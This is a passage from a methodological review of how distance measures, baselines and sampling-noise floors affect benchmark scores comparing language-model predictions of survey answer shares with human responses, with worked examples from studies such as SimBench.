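Giarimpampa and colleagues explain that the models gave too much weight to rare options. Chi-square divides each squared error by the human share, so a modest error on a rare answer can make up most of the total. This account of the formula is sound, but the rare shares are very uncertain in a survey of 20 people. Suppose ten people choose the first option, six the second, three the third and one the fourth, and a model answers (0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.20). One minus JS is 0.96 and the chi-square score is 0.68. If the person who chose the fourth option had picked the first instead, one minus JS would be 0.89 and the chi-square score would be 0.

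The two scores also follow different curves, so "high" and "low" values do not mean the same thing on both. The change in ranking is better evidence that the scores really conflict. It does not show which ranking is right. That depends on how much a researcher cares about rare options and how well the survey measured them.

Whether a model beats a trivial guess can depend only on whether the metric accounts for the order of the answer options. The base models that Grief-Albert and colleagues sampled as individual respondents won only about half of their comparisons with a uniform guess on TV, but 20 of 21 on WD. The largest model roughly tied with the guess on TV, but its average WD was 0.443 steps, against 0.582 for the guess. It chose particular options too often or too rarely, but the misplaced answers were usually close to people's answers. TV does not measure this closeness, which is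 useful to a researcher who wants to know how far opinion leans in one direction.

Łajewska and colleagues found the same split when they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate 1,000 people, with profiles built from answers to social science surveys. On OpinionQA questions about food and biomedical issues, the simulation and a uniform guess tied on TV at 0.37. The guess was slightly better on JS divergence (0.12 against 0.14), but the simulation was much better on WD (0.48 steps against 0.69).

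None of these distances tests whether the model's most popular answer matches the population's. On the sugar question, the simulated majority chose the opposite side from the human majority, yet the JS divergence was 0.03, which looks negligible. Łajewska and colleagues also reproduced a model that other researchers had trained on World Values Survey answers. Training lowered TV on 82.5 percent of the questions, but on 45.9 percent of those, the model's top answer still differed from the human one. They therefore check the top answer separately and count it as a match if it is statistically tied for first place among people.

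Comparing average answers can also give a different result from comparing distributions. On the worry item, the squared difference between averages would be zero for a model that always answers "some", although its TV is 0.70. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) includes a table of 25 studies that put survey questions to models. Three used the squared difference between average answers, five used accuracy, and only four used WD, KL or JS.

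Libovický computed both the squared difference and KL for several small models and found a correlation of only 0.465 between them. When Llama 3 replied with a bare number, drawing answers at random instead of always taking the likeliest words reduced its squared difference from the US average (0.098 to 0.073) but increased KL (1.71 to 2.99). Whether random sampling seems to improve the match therefore depends on the measure.

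Even closely related measures can diverge when averaged over questions. Shankar and colleagues asked Gemma 3 questions about religion in English and in Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka. The average JS divergence fell from 0.47 in English to 0.32 in Sinhala, while the average Hellinger distance fell only from 0.49 to 0.47. They conclude that using local languages makes the distributions overlap more but leaves more fundamental errors in place.

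A simpler possible explanation is that using Sinhala mainly reduced the worst mismatches. JS divergence behaves roughly like the square of Hellinger distance, so a few questions with very large mismatches weigh more in its average. Reducing those mismatches would lower JS divergence much more than Hellinger distance. Results for individual questions would show which explanation is correct.

Different measures sometimes lead to the same conclusion and differ only in how striking the result looks. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compares answers about affordable housing from Qwen, an open model, with answers from people, in 18 cells defined partly by party and housing tenure. As a baseline, it also compares two matched samples of people.

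| | Qwen and people | Two samples of people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.561 | 0.098 | 5.7 |
| JS divergence | 0.249 | 0.009 | 28 |
| WD (steps) | 0.721 | 0.147 | 4.9 |

In all 18 cells, on every measure, the model was further from people than the second human sample was. The JS ratio of 28 looks several times worse than the others because JS in effect squares the gaps, which makes small ones almost vanish. Its square root is 5.3, in line with the other two rows. Saying that a model is "28 times further away" than another sample therefore means little without naming the measure.

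### Which measure suits which question

*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* argues that the choice of measure can be arbitrary when nobody has specified what the measure should be sensitive to. Researchers can avoid this by deciding which errors matter before they look at the scores.

| What the researcher wants to know | Suitable measure | What it can miss |
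|---|---|---|
| How many answers would have to change? | TV | Near misses on an ordered scale; missing rare answers |
| How far along the scale are the answers off? | Normalized WD, on ordered answers only | A missing answer next to a common one |
| How well would the model's shares predict people's answers? | KL from human to model | Order; it also becomes infinite at a single zero |
| Could someone tell the model's answers from people's? | JS divergence in bits | Order; a changed majority at a low value |
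| How different are the shares, with extra weight on small ones? | Hellinger distance | Order |
| Does the model know the most popular answer? | A direct check of the top answer | Everything about the other shares |

For most surveys, TV is the best measure to report first because readers can understand it without explanation. On ordered questions, normalized WD should accompany it. Together they show how far the misplaced answers moved. A normalized WD close to TV means they crossed most of the scale, and one close to TV / (N − 1) means they moved only to an adjacent option.

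A survey that mixes ordered and unordered questions needs more than one measure. *Reward Model Perspectives* uses WD for ordered questions and JS distance for the rest. Merzlyakova and colleagues average WD and JS distance on every question. This reduces the effect of wrongly assuming that answers are ordered, but the combined score has no clear meaning, and JS distance made up about two-thirds of it in their free-text tests. Separate averages for the two kinds of question are easier to interpret. If researchers also publish the share of answers for each option, readers can compute other measures.

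## Turning distances into a benchmark score

On the worry item, a TV of 0.10 from people's answers looks small, but a uniform guess already has a TV of only 0.20. A model at 0.10 has therefore closed half the gap between that guess and a perfect match. The same comparison works for any distance D and any reference point:

score = 100 × [1 − D(model, people) / D(reference, people)].

The score is 100 for a perfect match, 0 for a model that does only as well as the reference, and negative for one that does worse.

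### Reference points

In the worry example, people over 50 answer (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05) and the younger half answers (0.20, 0.35, 0.30, 0.15). Four simple predictions then have these TVs:

| Prediction | TV from the whole population | TV from people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Everyone answers "a lot" | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The whole population's shares | 0 | 0.20 |
| The younger half's shares | 0.20 | 0.40 |

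A uniform guess requires knowing only the number of options. Putting all the probability on the most popular answer requires knowing which answer that is. The TV of this second baseline is one minus that answer's share, so the baseline is weak on the worry item but strong when nearly everyone agrees.

Using the whole population's shares as the reference tests whether a model captures anything specific to a particular group. Suppose a model is told to answer as people over 50 do, and its answers have a TV of 0.15 from theirs. It scores 57 with the uniform guess as the reference but only 25 with the population's shares, because much of its apparent skill comes from matching how people in general answer.

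This baseline can be hard to beat. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) trained a language model on published survey results to predict how demographic groups depart from their national figure. On 278 questions held out of training, using the national figure for every group gave an average TV of 0.056. A simple statistical model that added each group's typical departure reached 0.051, and the trained language model reached 0.045. The language model's TV was only 19 percent lower than the baseline's, though far below the TVs of 0.2 or more in other benchmarks. The model also received the national figure as input. Imam founded the company that sells the model and has not released its weights or training data, so outsiders cannot reproduce the result exactly.

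The distance between two human groups gives readers a sense of scale, as in Santurkar and colleagues' comparison with Democrats and Republicans. It is a poor threshold for passing, though, because a model could pass just because the researcher chose two groups that disagree strongly. Comparing a model with human guessers, such as the crowd workers in Meister and colleagues' benchmark, shows whether it estimates opinion better than ordinary people do.

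In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) similarly argue that scores on individual answers cannot be interpreted without predictors that use no language model for comparison.

### Good averages, poor distributions

A simple baseline can beat every model tested. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models replay a 2010 survey in which 52 Koreans in their twenties responded to 12 promotions for instant noodles. For each promotion, respondents said whether they would buy, which of three brands they would choose and how many packs they would take. Nobody had published the data, so the models are unlikely to have seen it in training.

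The main baseline, called the marginal baseline, pools the human answers from all 12 promotions and predicts the same distribution for each. On the number of packs, it compares with two of the models and two other baselines as follows:

| Prediction | Error in the average (packs) | Correlation with people across promotions | WD (packs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal baseline | 0.58 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.43 | 0.77 | 1.47 |
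| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.73 | 0.54 | 1.81 |
| Everyone takes the average number | 0 | 1 | 2.67 |
| Uniform guess | 4.48 | 0 | 4.62 |

Gemini was good at predicting which promotions would sell more packs, and Qwen came closest to the average number of packs. Gemini also had the best distribution of any model, but it was still more than twice as far from the distribution of people's answers as the marginal baseline was. The models' answers varied too little within each promotion.

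Moon and colleagues conclude that comparing averages alone can mislead. The row in which everyone takes the average number supports this, because it gets every average exactly right but has a worse distribution than eight of the ten models. However, the marginal baseline also beat every model on the average, so a researcher who had included it would have seen a problem without looking at distributions.

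On brand choice, the best model did far better than the marginal baseline, with a JS divergence of 0.014 against 0.074. However, the prompts gave the models each respondent's division of preference among the three brands, and a stricter baseline would have used this information too. On whether people would buy at all, four models answered yes every time and were off by only about five percentage points, because people said yes about 95 percent of the time.

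The marginal baseline had an advantage because it included the human answers to the promotion it was predicting. The promotions also changed people's answers only modestly, so a prediction that ignores the promotions is hard to beat.

### SimBench

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) builds the comparison with a uniform guess into its score. It combines 20 existing datasets in one multiple-choice format, including opinion surveys such as OpinionQA and Afrobarometer, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality questionnaires and ratings of jokes. The participants come from more than 130 countries.

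The benchmark has two parts. One contains 7,167 questions, each with the answers of all participants in its dataset. The other contains 6,343 pairs of a question and a demographic group, drawn from five large surveys. The researchers tested 45 models. They read base models' answer shares from token probabilities and asked instruction-tuned models to state percentages.

For a single question, the idea behind the score is

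S = 100 × [1 − TV(model, people) / TV(uniform, people)].

This formula gives extreme scores when people's answers are split almost evenly. If the human shares are (0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24), a uniform guess has a TV of 0.01. A model that predicts (0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20) has a TV of 0.04 and would score −300 for a small error. If the human shares were exactly equal, the formula would divide by zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average TV of the uniform guess over all questions in the dataset.

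Suppose a dataset contains only this nearly even question and the worry item, on which the model's TV is 0.10. The average TV of the uniform guess is (0.01 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.105. With this average as the denominator for both questions, the model scores 62 on the nearly even question and 5 on the worry item, for an average of 33. If each question had its own denominator, the average would be −125.

The average score of 33 means that the model's average TV of 0.07 is a third lower than 0.105. Scores on single questions have no clear meaning, since the model gets 62 on the question where it did worse than the uniform guess.

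Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80, followed by GPT-4.1 at 34.55 and DeepSeek-R1 at 34.52. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Larger models in a family usually did better. Extra reasoning before the answer made little difference, and Claude's score fell slightly, to 39.46, when it was used.

Claude's average TV was 0.191, 45 percent lower than the uniform guess's 0.348. The benchmark score is about 41 rather than 45 because the benchmark divides Claude's TV by the uniform guess's within each dataset before averaging. This gives more weight to datasets where people's answers are nearly even, and Claude did relatively worse on those.

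The score does not show whether a model is closer to people's answers or to a uniform guess, because it does not include the distance between the model and the uniform guess. A model that answers the worry item (0.40, 0.30, 0.08, 0.22) scores 40, but its TV distance is 0.12 from people's answers and 0.20 from the uniform guess. So a score of 40.80 is not enough to support what Hu and colleagues write, that the best model's predictions remain closer to a uniform distribution than to people's answers.

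The overall score also hides large differences between datasets. The best models reached about 60 on OpinionQA but did worse on gambles and moral dilemmas. They often did worse than a uniform guess on questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs, and on ratings of jokes.

### Consensus and division

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They sorted the questions by the evenness of people's answers, from 0 (full agreement) to 1 (equal shares). Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions with strong consensus. The gain shrank steadily as answers became more even, reached zero at an evenness of about 0.8 and became a loss above that. The worry item has an evenness of 0.92, which is in the range where tuning tended to lower the score.

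The researchers' explanation is that tuning teaches a model to concentrate on one good answer. They estimate from a statistical breakdown that tuning lowered the score by 1.7 points by making predictions less even and raised it by 6.5 points in other ways, probably including better understanding of the instructions. The net gain of 4.7 points is consistent with the tuned models' lead at the top of the ranking.

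SimBench's comparison of base and tuned models changes the task as well as the training. The tuned models predict a group's shares, while reading a base model's token probabilities is closer to having it answer as an individual. Grief-Albert and colleagues call the first task estimation and the second emulation, and suggest that earlier studies conflict partly because researchers treated the two as one task.

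A model can also do well on divided questions just by making flat predictions, such as a uniform guess, because these get closer to people's answers as the answers become more even. The base models' smaller errors on divided questions may therefore come partly from flat predictions and partly from modeling disagreement better.

### Why Mongolia came second

The same effect can distort a ranking of countries. Liu and colleagues asked OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, to state percentages for World Values Survey questions without saying whose answers to give. They then ranked 66 countries and regions by how well the model's percentages matched the answers of people there. Mongolia came second, just behind the United States, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. According to the researchers, this is because Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly across the options, and the model's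 percentages are also fairly even.

The scores in the first two rows below are one minus normalized WD. The last row rescales them with the uniform guess as the reference.

| | United States | Mongolia | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.892 | 0.888 | 0.767 |
| Uniform guess | 0.800 | 0.863 | 0.750 |
| Share of the gap closed | 46% | 18% | 7% |

A score of 0.85 would thus be clearly better than a uniform guess's score for the United States but worse than its score for Mongolia. The model's percentages for Mongolia are not wrong, but their high score is weak evidence that it knows anything about Mongolian opinion. The result is also specific to one model, since Mongolia ranked between 8th and 26th for the other five in the study.

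To address this, Liu and colleagues score their mixture of stated percentages and log-probabilities, which moves Mongolia from second to tenth for OLMo and down 11 places on average across the six models. They checked the new rankings against a test of everyday cultural knowledge. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the mixture's scores tracked the models' knowledge of each country better than the stated percentages' scores did. But the test covers only 11 of the 66 countries and regions, and Mongolia is not one of them. Reporting the uniform guess's score for each country is simpler and leaves the model's percentages unchanged.

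### Which questions count

A benchmark score is an average over the questions its designers include, so a different selection can reverse a ranking. Suppose model F has an average TV of 0.05 on questions that divide the population and 0.30 on questions with consensus, while model G has 0.25 and 0.05. With equal numbers of each type, G ranks higher because its average distance is lower, at 0.15 compared with 0.175 for F. If four-fifths of the questions are divided, F ranks higher, with 0.10 compared with 0.21 for G.

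Researchers who keep only contentious questions may mean questions that split the population evenly or questions on which demographic groups differ. A question can split the population evenly with the same split in every group, so the two criteria can select different questions. Even splits favor models with flat predictions, while group differences make the national figure a worse prediction for each group and so favor models that can predict how groups differ.

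SimBench's group part uses questions on which groups differ, and some models change rank there. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was slightly ahead of o4-mini-high on the population questions, with a TV of 0.229 against 0.235, but clearly behind on the group questions, with 0.246 against 0.214.

The score also depends on how many questions come from each dataset. Hu and colleagues used at most 500 questions per dataset for the population part. Without this cap, a dataset of gambles with 14,568 questions would have outweighed most of the others. Small datasets still count for little. One questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes supplies 22 of the 7,167 questions, so GPT-4.1's score of 61.9 on it contributes about 0.2 points to the model's average on that part. It would contribute 3.1 points if all 20 datasets had equal weight. GPT-4.1 leads DeepSeek-R1 by 0.03 points overall, so the choice of weighting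 alone could decide their order.

Even with the cap, the five surveys used in both parts supply about two-thirds of all test cases. The overall score therefore mainly measures how well models predict survey answers, which is also the task they do best.

An average also does not show how often one model beats another. Imam's trained model had a 12 percent lower average error than the statistical model but was better on only 168 of the 278 questions. Those questions yielded 114,729 group results, but the results for one question tend to be good or bad together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent results would. Imam therefore calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole questions.

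### Scores for newer models

The newest models in the published SimBench results date from spring 2025. Imam tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 in November 2026, giving them the national figure and asking for percentages. On 2,145 group results from recent surveys, their average TV was between 0.037 and 0.039, about a quarter lower than the 0.051 from using the national figure for every group. But most of the questions had appeared in earlier surveys, so each group's result could also be estimated by adding its previous difference from the national figure to the new national figure. This gave a TV of 0.041, and the Claude models' TV was only 4 to 8 percent lower.

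Newer models did much worse in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), which compares simulated populations with the participants in 15 social science experiments. Three frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5, had larger errors in their answer distributions than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller open model. In one experiment, the frontier models' answers did not vary within a condition. The two studies use different questions and measures, but the contrast fits the earlier finding that current models are more accurate when they state the share of people who would give each answer than when they simulate respondents.

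## Sampling noise in the human data and the best attainable score

The human shares are estimated from a sample, so even a model that gave the population's exact shares would be some distance from the estimates. Treating a distance of zero as attainable would therefore count the survey's sampling error against the model. Wu and Bodhwani warn that reported differences in performance can be smaller than the uncertainty in the human data.

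### Why a perfect model has a positive distance

Suppose the population's true shares on the worry item are exactly (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10). In a random sample of 100 people, the four answers might get 44, 27, 21 and 8 responses. A model that gives the true shares has a TV from this sample of ½ × (0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.02) = 0.05. Another sample of 100 would usually give a different distance, but almost never zero. The noise floor is a perfect model's average distance over all possible samples.

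Adding questions to a benchmark makes the average distance more stable but does not lower the floor set by sampling noise, because distances are never negative and so cannot cancel out. A model can score below the floor on one question by luck. If it does so across a whole survey, it has probably been exposed to the published results and is reproducing the sample along with its random errors.

The size of the floor follows from the spread of a sample share. With n respondents, the share choosing answer a varies around its true value p(a) with a standard deviation of √[p(a)(1 − p(a))/n]. These errors are roughly normally distributed, and the average absolute size of a normal error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. TV is half the sum of the absolute errors. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even though the shares depend on one another, so

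floor ≈ ½ Σ √[2p(a)(1 − p(a)) / (πn)].

For the worry item with 100 respondents, the steps are:

| Answer | True share | Standard deviation | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 0.40 | 0.049 | 0.039 |
| Some | 0.30 | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| A little | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.032 |
| Not at all | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.024 |

The last column adds up to about 0.132, and half of that, 0.066, is the floor. Halving the floor takes four times as many respondents. It is 0.021 with 1,000 respondents and 0.007 with 10,000.

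The floor also depends on how many options a question has and how evenly the answers divide among them. With 100 respondents and evenly divided answers, the floor is 0.040 for two options, 0.069 for four and 0.120 for ten. If 97 percent choose one of four options and the rest divide evenly among the other three, it is 0.019. Benchmarks made of contested questions therefore have higher floors than ordinary surveys of the same size.

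Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, use this formula to compute a floor for every group and question in their data. When they checked the formula by drawing samples from known distributions, it overstated the true floor by at most 4 percent for samples as small as 20 people. For a weighted survey, n should be the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise.

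The smallest survey in OpinionQA has about 2,500 respondents, so the floor for the whole public is about 0.013 on a question like the worry item. The book ratings in Meister and colleagues' benchmark are much noisier. With 38 ratings per book and answers spread as they are on the worry item, the floor is 0.11, and it rises to 0.15 for a group that makes up half the raters.

Other distances have floors too. For Wasserstein distance, the same reasoning applies to the running totals along the scale. On the worry item with 100 respondents, a perfect model would have a normalized WD of about 0.033.

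### Noise in the model's own shares

If a researcher estimates the model's shares by counting m sampled answers, those shares vary just as a survey of m people would. The formula then gives the noise on the model's side, with m in place of n and the model's own probabilities in place of p. A perfect model whose sampled answers are compared with n respondents has both kinds of noise, and the variances add:

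floor ≈ ½ Σ √[(2p(a)(1 − p(a))/π) × (1/n + 1/m)].

With 1,000 respondents and 30 sampled answers, the floor on the worry item is 0.122, nearly six times the 0.021 that comes from the respondents alone. The floor falls to 0.069 with 100 sampled answers and to 0.029 with 1,000. Sampling more answers from a model is usually much cheaper than interviewing more people, so there is rarely a good reason to let the model's answers contribute most of the noise.

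One of Rennard and Xypolopoulos's tests used only about ten simulated people per group and question. With so few, sampling noise in the model's answers alone produces a total variation distance (TV) of about 0.2, and they warn against using those results to judge absolute accuracy.

Stated percentages also vary from one call to the next. When the same researchers ran GPT-4o-mini four times on one survey, each time asking it to divide 1,000 imagined people among the options, pairs of runs differed by a TV of about 0.119 on average. The average error over all questions hardly changed between runs, but each run's variation can still add to the distances being averaged. Averaging the percentages from several calls before computing the distance reduces this effect.

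### Estimating the floor by splitting the sample

A researcher who has the individual answers can measure the noise directly:

1. Divide the respondents at random into two halves.
2. Compute the shares in each half, using the survey weights if there are any.
3. Compute the distance between the two halves.
4. Repeat with new random splits, and average over splits and questions.

Both halves of the sample come from the same population, so any distance between them is noise. For a simple random sample, this distance averages about twice the floor for the full sample. Halving the number of respondents multiplies the noise by √2, and comparing two samples with each other, instead of one with the population, multiplies it by √2 again. With 100 respondents to the worry item, the two halves of 50 would differ by a TV of 0.13 on average, and dividing by two gives the floor of 0.066.

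Splitting a group in half needs no assumption about the shape of the errors, and it automatically includes the weights' effect on the noise. In the Pew data, Rennard and Xypolopoulos found split-half distances only 1 to 2 percent above what the formula predicts. They required at least 20 people in each half, so they relied on the formula for groups smaller than 40.

Neither method detects an error that both halves share. If a question is badly worded, or a panel has too few people who distrust pollsters, both halves will be biased in the same way, so their results will still agree.

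### Why TV noise cannot simply be subtracted

Subtracting the floor from a model's TV removes too much. Suppose the model puts "a lot" ten points too high, and the sample share for that answer is usually within five points of the population share. Sampling errors then make the gap look larger about as often as they make it look smaller, so the average gap stays close to ten points. Noise inflates an absolute error mainly where the model is nearly right. The table gives the average TV that three sets of answers to the worry item would get. Model A, from the comparison of distances, answers (0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0).

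| Answers | True TV | Average TV, 1,000 respondents | Average TV, 100 respondents | The same, minus the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The population's exact shares | 0 | 0.021 | 0.066 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.135 | 0.069 |
| Uniform guess | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.205 | 0.139 |

Noise adds 0.066 to the perfect model's distance but only 0.005 to the uniform guess's distance. Small samples therefore make good and bad models look more alike. They also keep a perfect model from reaching 100 on any score that uses the uniform guess as its reference. On this question, a perfect model would score about 100 × (1 − 0.066/0.205) = 68 with 100 respondents and about 90 with 1,000.

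The floor still bounds a model's true TV, which on average lies between the measured TV minus the floor and the measured TV.

Squared distances can be corrected exactly. If q(a) is the model's share and p̂(a) is the share in the sample, the average squared gap is

average of [p̂(a) − q(a)]² = [p(a) − q(a)]² + p(a)(1 − p(a))/n.

The cross term between the model's error and the sampling error averages to zero, so the noise is a separate amount that does not depend on how good the model is. An unbiased estimate of the true squared distance is therefore

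Σ [p̂(a) − q(a)]² − Σ p̂(a)(1 − p̂(a))/(n − 1).

Model A's true squared distance is 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.020. With 100 respondents, the average measured value is 0.027, and the correction removes the extra 0.007. If the model's shares come from m sampled answers, the researcher also subtracts a corresponding term for the model's sampling noise.

The corrected value can be negative on a single question. Setting negative values to zero would bring the bias back, so the researcher should average over questions first. The drawback of the exact correction is that it uses a squared distance, which has no everyday meaning and gives large gaps extra weight.

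Rennard and Xypolopoulos needed an exact correction for sampling noise to test whether real groups become more distinctive when more attributes define them. Groups defined by three attributes are small, so noise alone would make them look unusual. After the correction, the average squared distance from the whole population was 0.0082 for groups defined by one attribute, 0.0147 for two and 0.0204 for three, so noise does not explain the increase.

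The choice of correction can change which group appears to benefit more from training. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) trained small models to predict the answer shares of US groups, and estimated a floor for each group by resampling its respondents. These are the results for Llama 2 7B on OpinionQA, in Wasserstein distance:

| Group | Floor | Before training | After training | Reduction | Reduction after subtracting the floor |
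|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 0.043 | 0.161 | 0.101 | 37% | 51% |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.013 | 0.195 | 0.115 | 41% | 44% |

Training appears to have helped more with older people when measured by raw distance, but more with people who did not finish high school when the floor is subtracted from each distance. The second result is also unreliable, because subtracting the floor overcorrects most where the floor is high. A rough correction that subtracts the squared floor from the squared distance gives an improvement of about 41 percent for both groups.

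### Bootstrap intervals on both sides

A bootstrap estimates how much a result might change with other respondents. The researcher draws n people with replacement from the sample of n, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and computes the distance again. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95 percent of the distances form an interval.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* does this for demographic groups in the World Values Survey, holding the model's answers fixed. A group can have 15 respondents or 350. The study ranks groups by the lower end of the interval to pick the five that a model represents worst, because ranking by the distance itself would tend to pick small groups with noisy answers.

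Holding the model's shares fixed is right when they come from log-probabilities, which have no counting noise. If the shares come from sampled answers, each round should also resample those answers. If they come from stated percentages, each round should draw from repeated calls. When the model's shares would change on a second run, an interval that leaves out this variation is too narrow.

A bootstrap does not remove the floor, because each resample adds new noise to the noise already in the sample. For a perfect model and 100 respondents, the resampled distances would average about 0.093, even though the measured distance averages 0.066 and the true distance is zero. The interval would not include zero, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the model is imperfect. The unbiased squared distance avoids this problem.

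Comparing two models is easier, because the researcher can score both against the same resampled people and record the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) likewise recommends computing differences between models question by question. Much of the noise affects both models alike, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

The researcher also has to choose what to resample. If the same people answered many questions, each round should draw people and keep all of each person's answers, because a sample with too many anxious people will be skewed on several questions at once. Rennard and Xypolopoulos resample entire Pew surveys, since results from one survey share respondents and subject matter.

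### What noise explained in 15 Pew surveys

Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared eight models with human answers from 15 surveys of Pew's panel, conducted between 2017 and 2021. They computed the answer shares of every group with at least 20 respondents, defined by up to three attributes such as age, race and party. Groups quickly become small as attributes are added, and a single survey has only about thirty Black Republicans. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the split-half distances, using the limits on the true TV and the rule that the floor is half the split-half distance.

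| Attributes | Split-half TV | GPT-4o-mini's TV | Floor | Limits on GPT-4o-mini's true TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.079 | 0.212 | 0.040 | 0.17–0.21 |
| Two | 0.120 | 0.238 | 0.060 | 0.18–0.24 |
| Three | 0.147 | 0.269 | 0.074 | 0.20–0.27 |

GPT-4o-mini's errors are 1.8 to 2.7 times the split-half distance, which the researchers use as their floor and call conservative. They are about four to five times the floor for the full groups, so noise cannot account for errors of that size. The newer GPT-5.5 had errors 34 to 38 percent lower on the two surveys where it was tested, so noise could make up a larger share of its errors.

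The researchers also conclude that adding attributes has little effect on the model's error once they account for the rising floor. The limits in the table are consistent with a constant error of about 0.20 in all three rows, but also with a real increase. Their main finding, that models given several attributes act mostly on one of them, is based on other tests.

Noise had its clearest effect on the results for rare profiles. After the researchers subtracted the expected noise from every group's error, models did slightly worse on typical profiles than on rare ones. The uncorrected errors had seemed to confirm earlier research, which predicted that models would do worst on people with unusual combinations of attributes, such as Republican atheists. But rare groups have few respondents, so their measured errors contain more noise. For Republican atheists, the average TV was 0.277, and by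 the formula, noise accounts for up to 0.099 of that.

That reversal may come from subtracting too much from the small groups. Their second check avoids this problem by using only groups with at least 100 respondents, where noise is small. Among these groups, they found no significant relation between how unusual a profile was and how badly the model did. This is good evidence that the original pattern came from group size, although the check leaves out the smallest groups, which include many of the rarest profiles.

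### Ceilings for correlations

Some studies use a correlation to measure how well a model's answers reproduce which countries or groups score higher than others. Sampling noise lowers the highest possible correlation, much as it raises the lowest possible distance. That maximum depends on the reliability of the survey results, which is the share of their variance that reflects real differences.

To estimate reliability, the researcher splits the respondents within each country, computes each country's average in both halves, and correlates the halves across countries. The full sample is more reliable than its halves. If the halves correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of the full sample at

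reliability = 2r / (1 + r).

The ceiling on the correlation is the square root of the human data's reliability, because sampling noise affects only the human data, not a perfect model's predictions. If the two halves of the human sample correlate at 0.68, the reliability of the full sample is 0.81 and a perfect model would reach a correlation of 0.90.

That is the average ceiling Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) found in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. In the survey they used, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 150 everyday scenarios are, such as laughing out loud or kissing in various places. Each society's average for a scenario comes from a median of 54 ratings, and about a fifth of the variation in these averages between societies is noise. Four models each estimated the averages five times. For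 each scenario, the researchers correlated the estimates with the survey averages across societies.

| Model | Average correlation | Corrected correlation | Reliability of the model's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.94 |

All four are far below 0.90, so noise in the survey data does not explain why the models did badly. Each corrected figure is the correlation divided by the square root of the product of the survey's reliability and the model's reliability. It estimates how well the model would do if a researcher surveyed very many people and averaged very many calls. The correction raises GPT-5.4's score most because its answers vary most from call to call. Correcting for noise in the survey is fair to every model, but correcting for a model's own inconsistency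 gives a score that someone who asks it five times will not get.

Noise also exaggerates how much societies differ. Before correction, the models' estimates varied 43 to 49 percent as much between societies as the survey averages did. After Eriksson and colleagues removed the noise from the survey's variation, the figures rose only to 47 to 54 percent, so the models still made societies look far too similar.

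The ceiling of 0.90 accounts only for random sampling error. On average, 70 percent of respondents in a society were students, so splitting a sample typically produces two halves that are both mostly students. The researchers tested the effect of having so many students separately. The averages for students alone were almost identical to those for everyone in the samples. Asking GPT-5 about students specifically hardly improved its correlations, but neither check replaces a nationally representative sample.

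The best attainable score can be high for one result from a survey and low for another. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), two halves of the sample correlated at 0.98 on average answers but only 0.35 on ideology.

### When the score combines several measures

No simple formula gives the ceiling for a score with several components, but a researcher can estimate it by scoring real people's answers as if a model had produced them. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, did this with a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 questions about their work. Their score has a maximum of 1 and combines the match in answer shares, correlations between questions, the consistency of a scale, an indirect effect of attitudes on performance, and differences between groups.

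Scoring the answers of 53 people, a held-out fifth of the sample, against those of the rest gave 0.825. The best of 37 language models, MiniMax M3, scored 0.814, which looks almost perfect if 0.825 is taken as the best attainable score.

However, 0.825 is probably too low a ceiling for the language models, because it comes from a sample of 53 people, which is noisier than the 100 people each model simulated. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore also scored the real answers of the 100 people whose profiles the models received. These answers scored 0.886, but the 100 people are among the 263 they were scored against, which tends to raise the score. A fair ceiling for 100 new people is probably between 0.825 and 0.886.

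A ceiling also applies only to predictions made without access to the answers being predicted. The researchers fitted a statistical model that reproduces each question's answer shares and the correlations between questions. It scored 0.936, above both human results, when fitted to all 263 people, including the simulated group. It scored 0.824 when fitted only to the 163 people outside that group.

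The components show how a total close to the ceiling can hide a large gap:

| | Total | Match in answer shares | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 people set aside | 0.825 | 0.981 | 0.720 |
| 100 simulated people's real answers | 0.886 | 0.996 | 0.707 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.814 | 0.713 | 0.998 |

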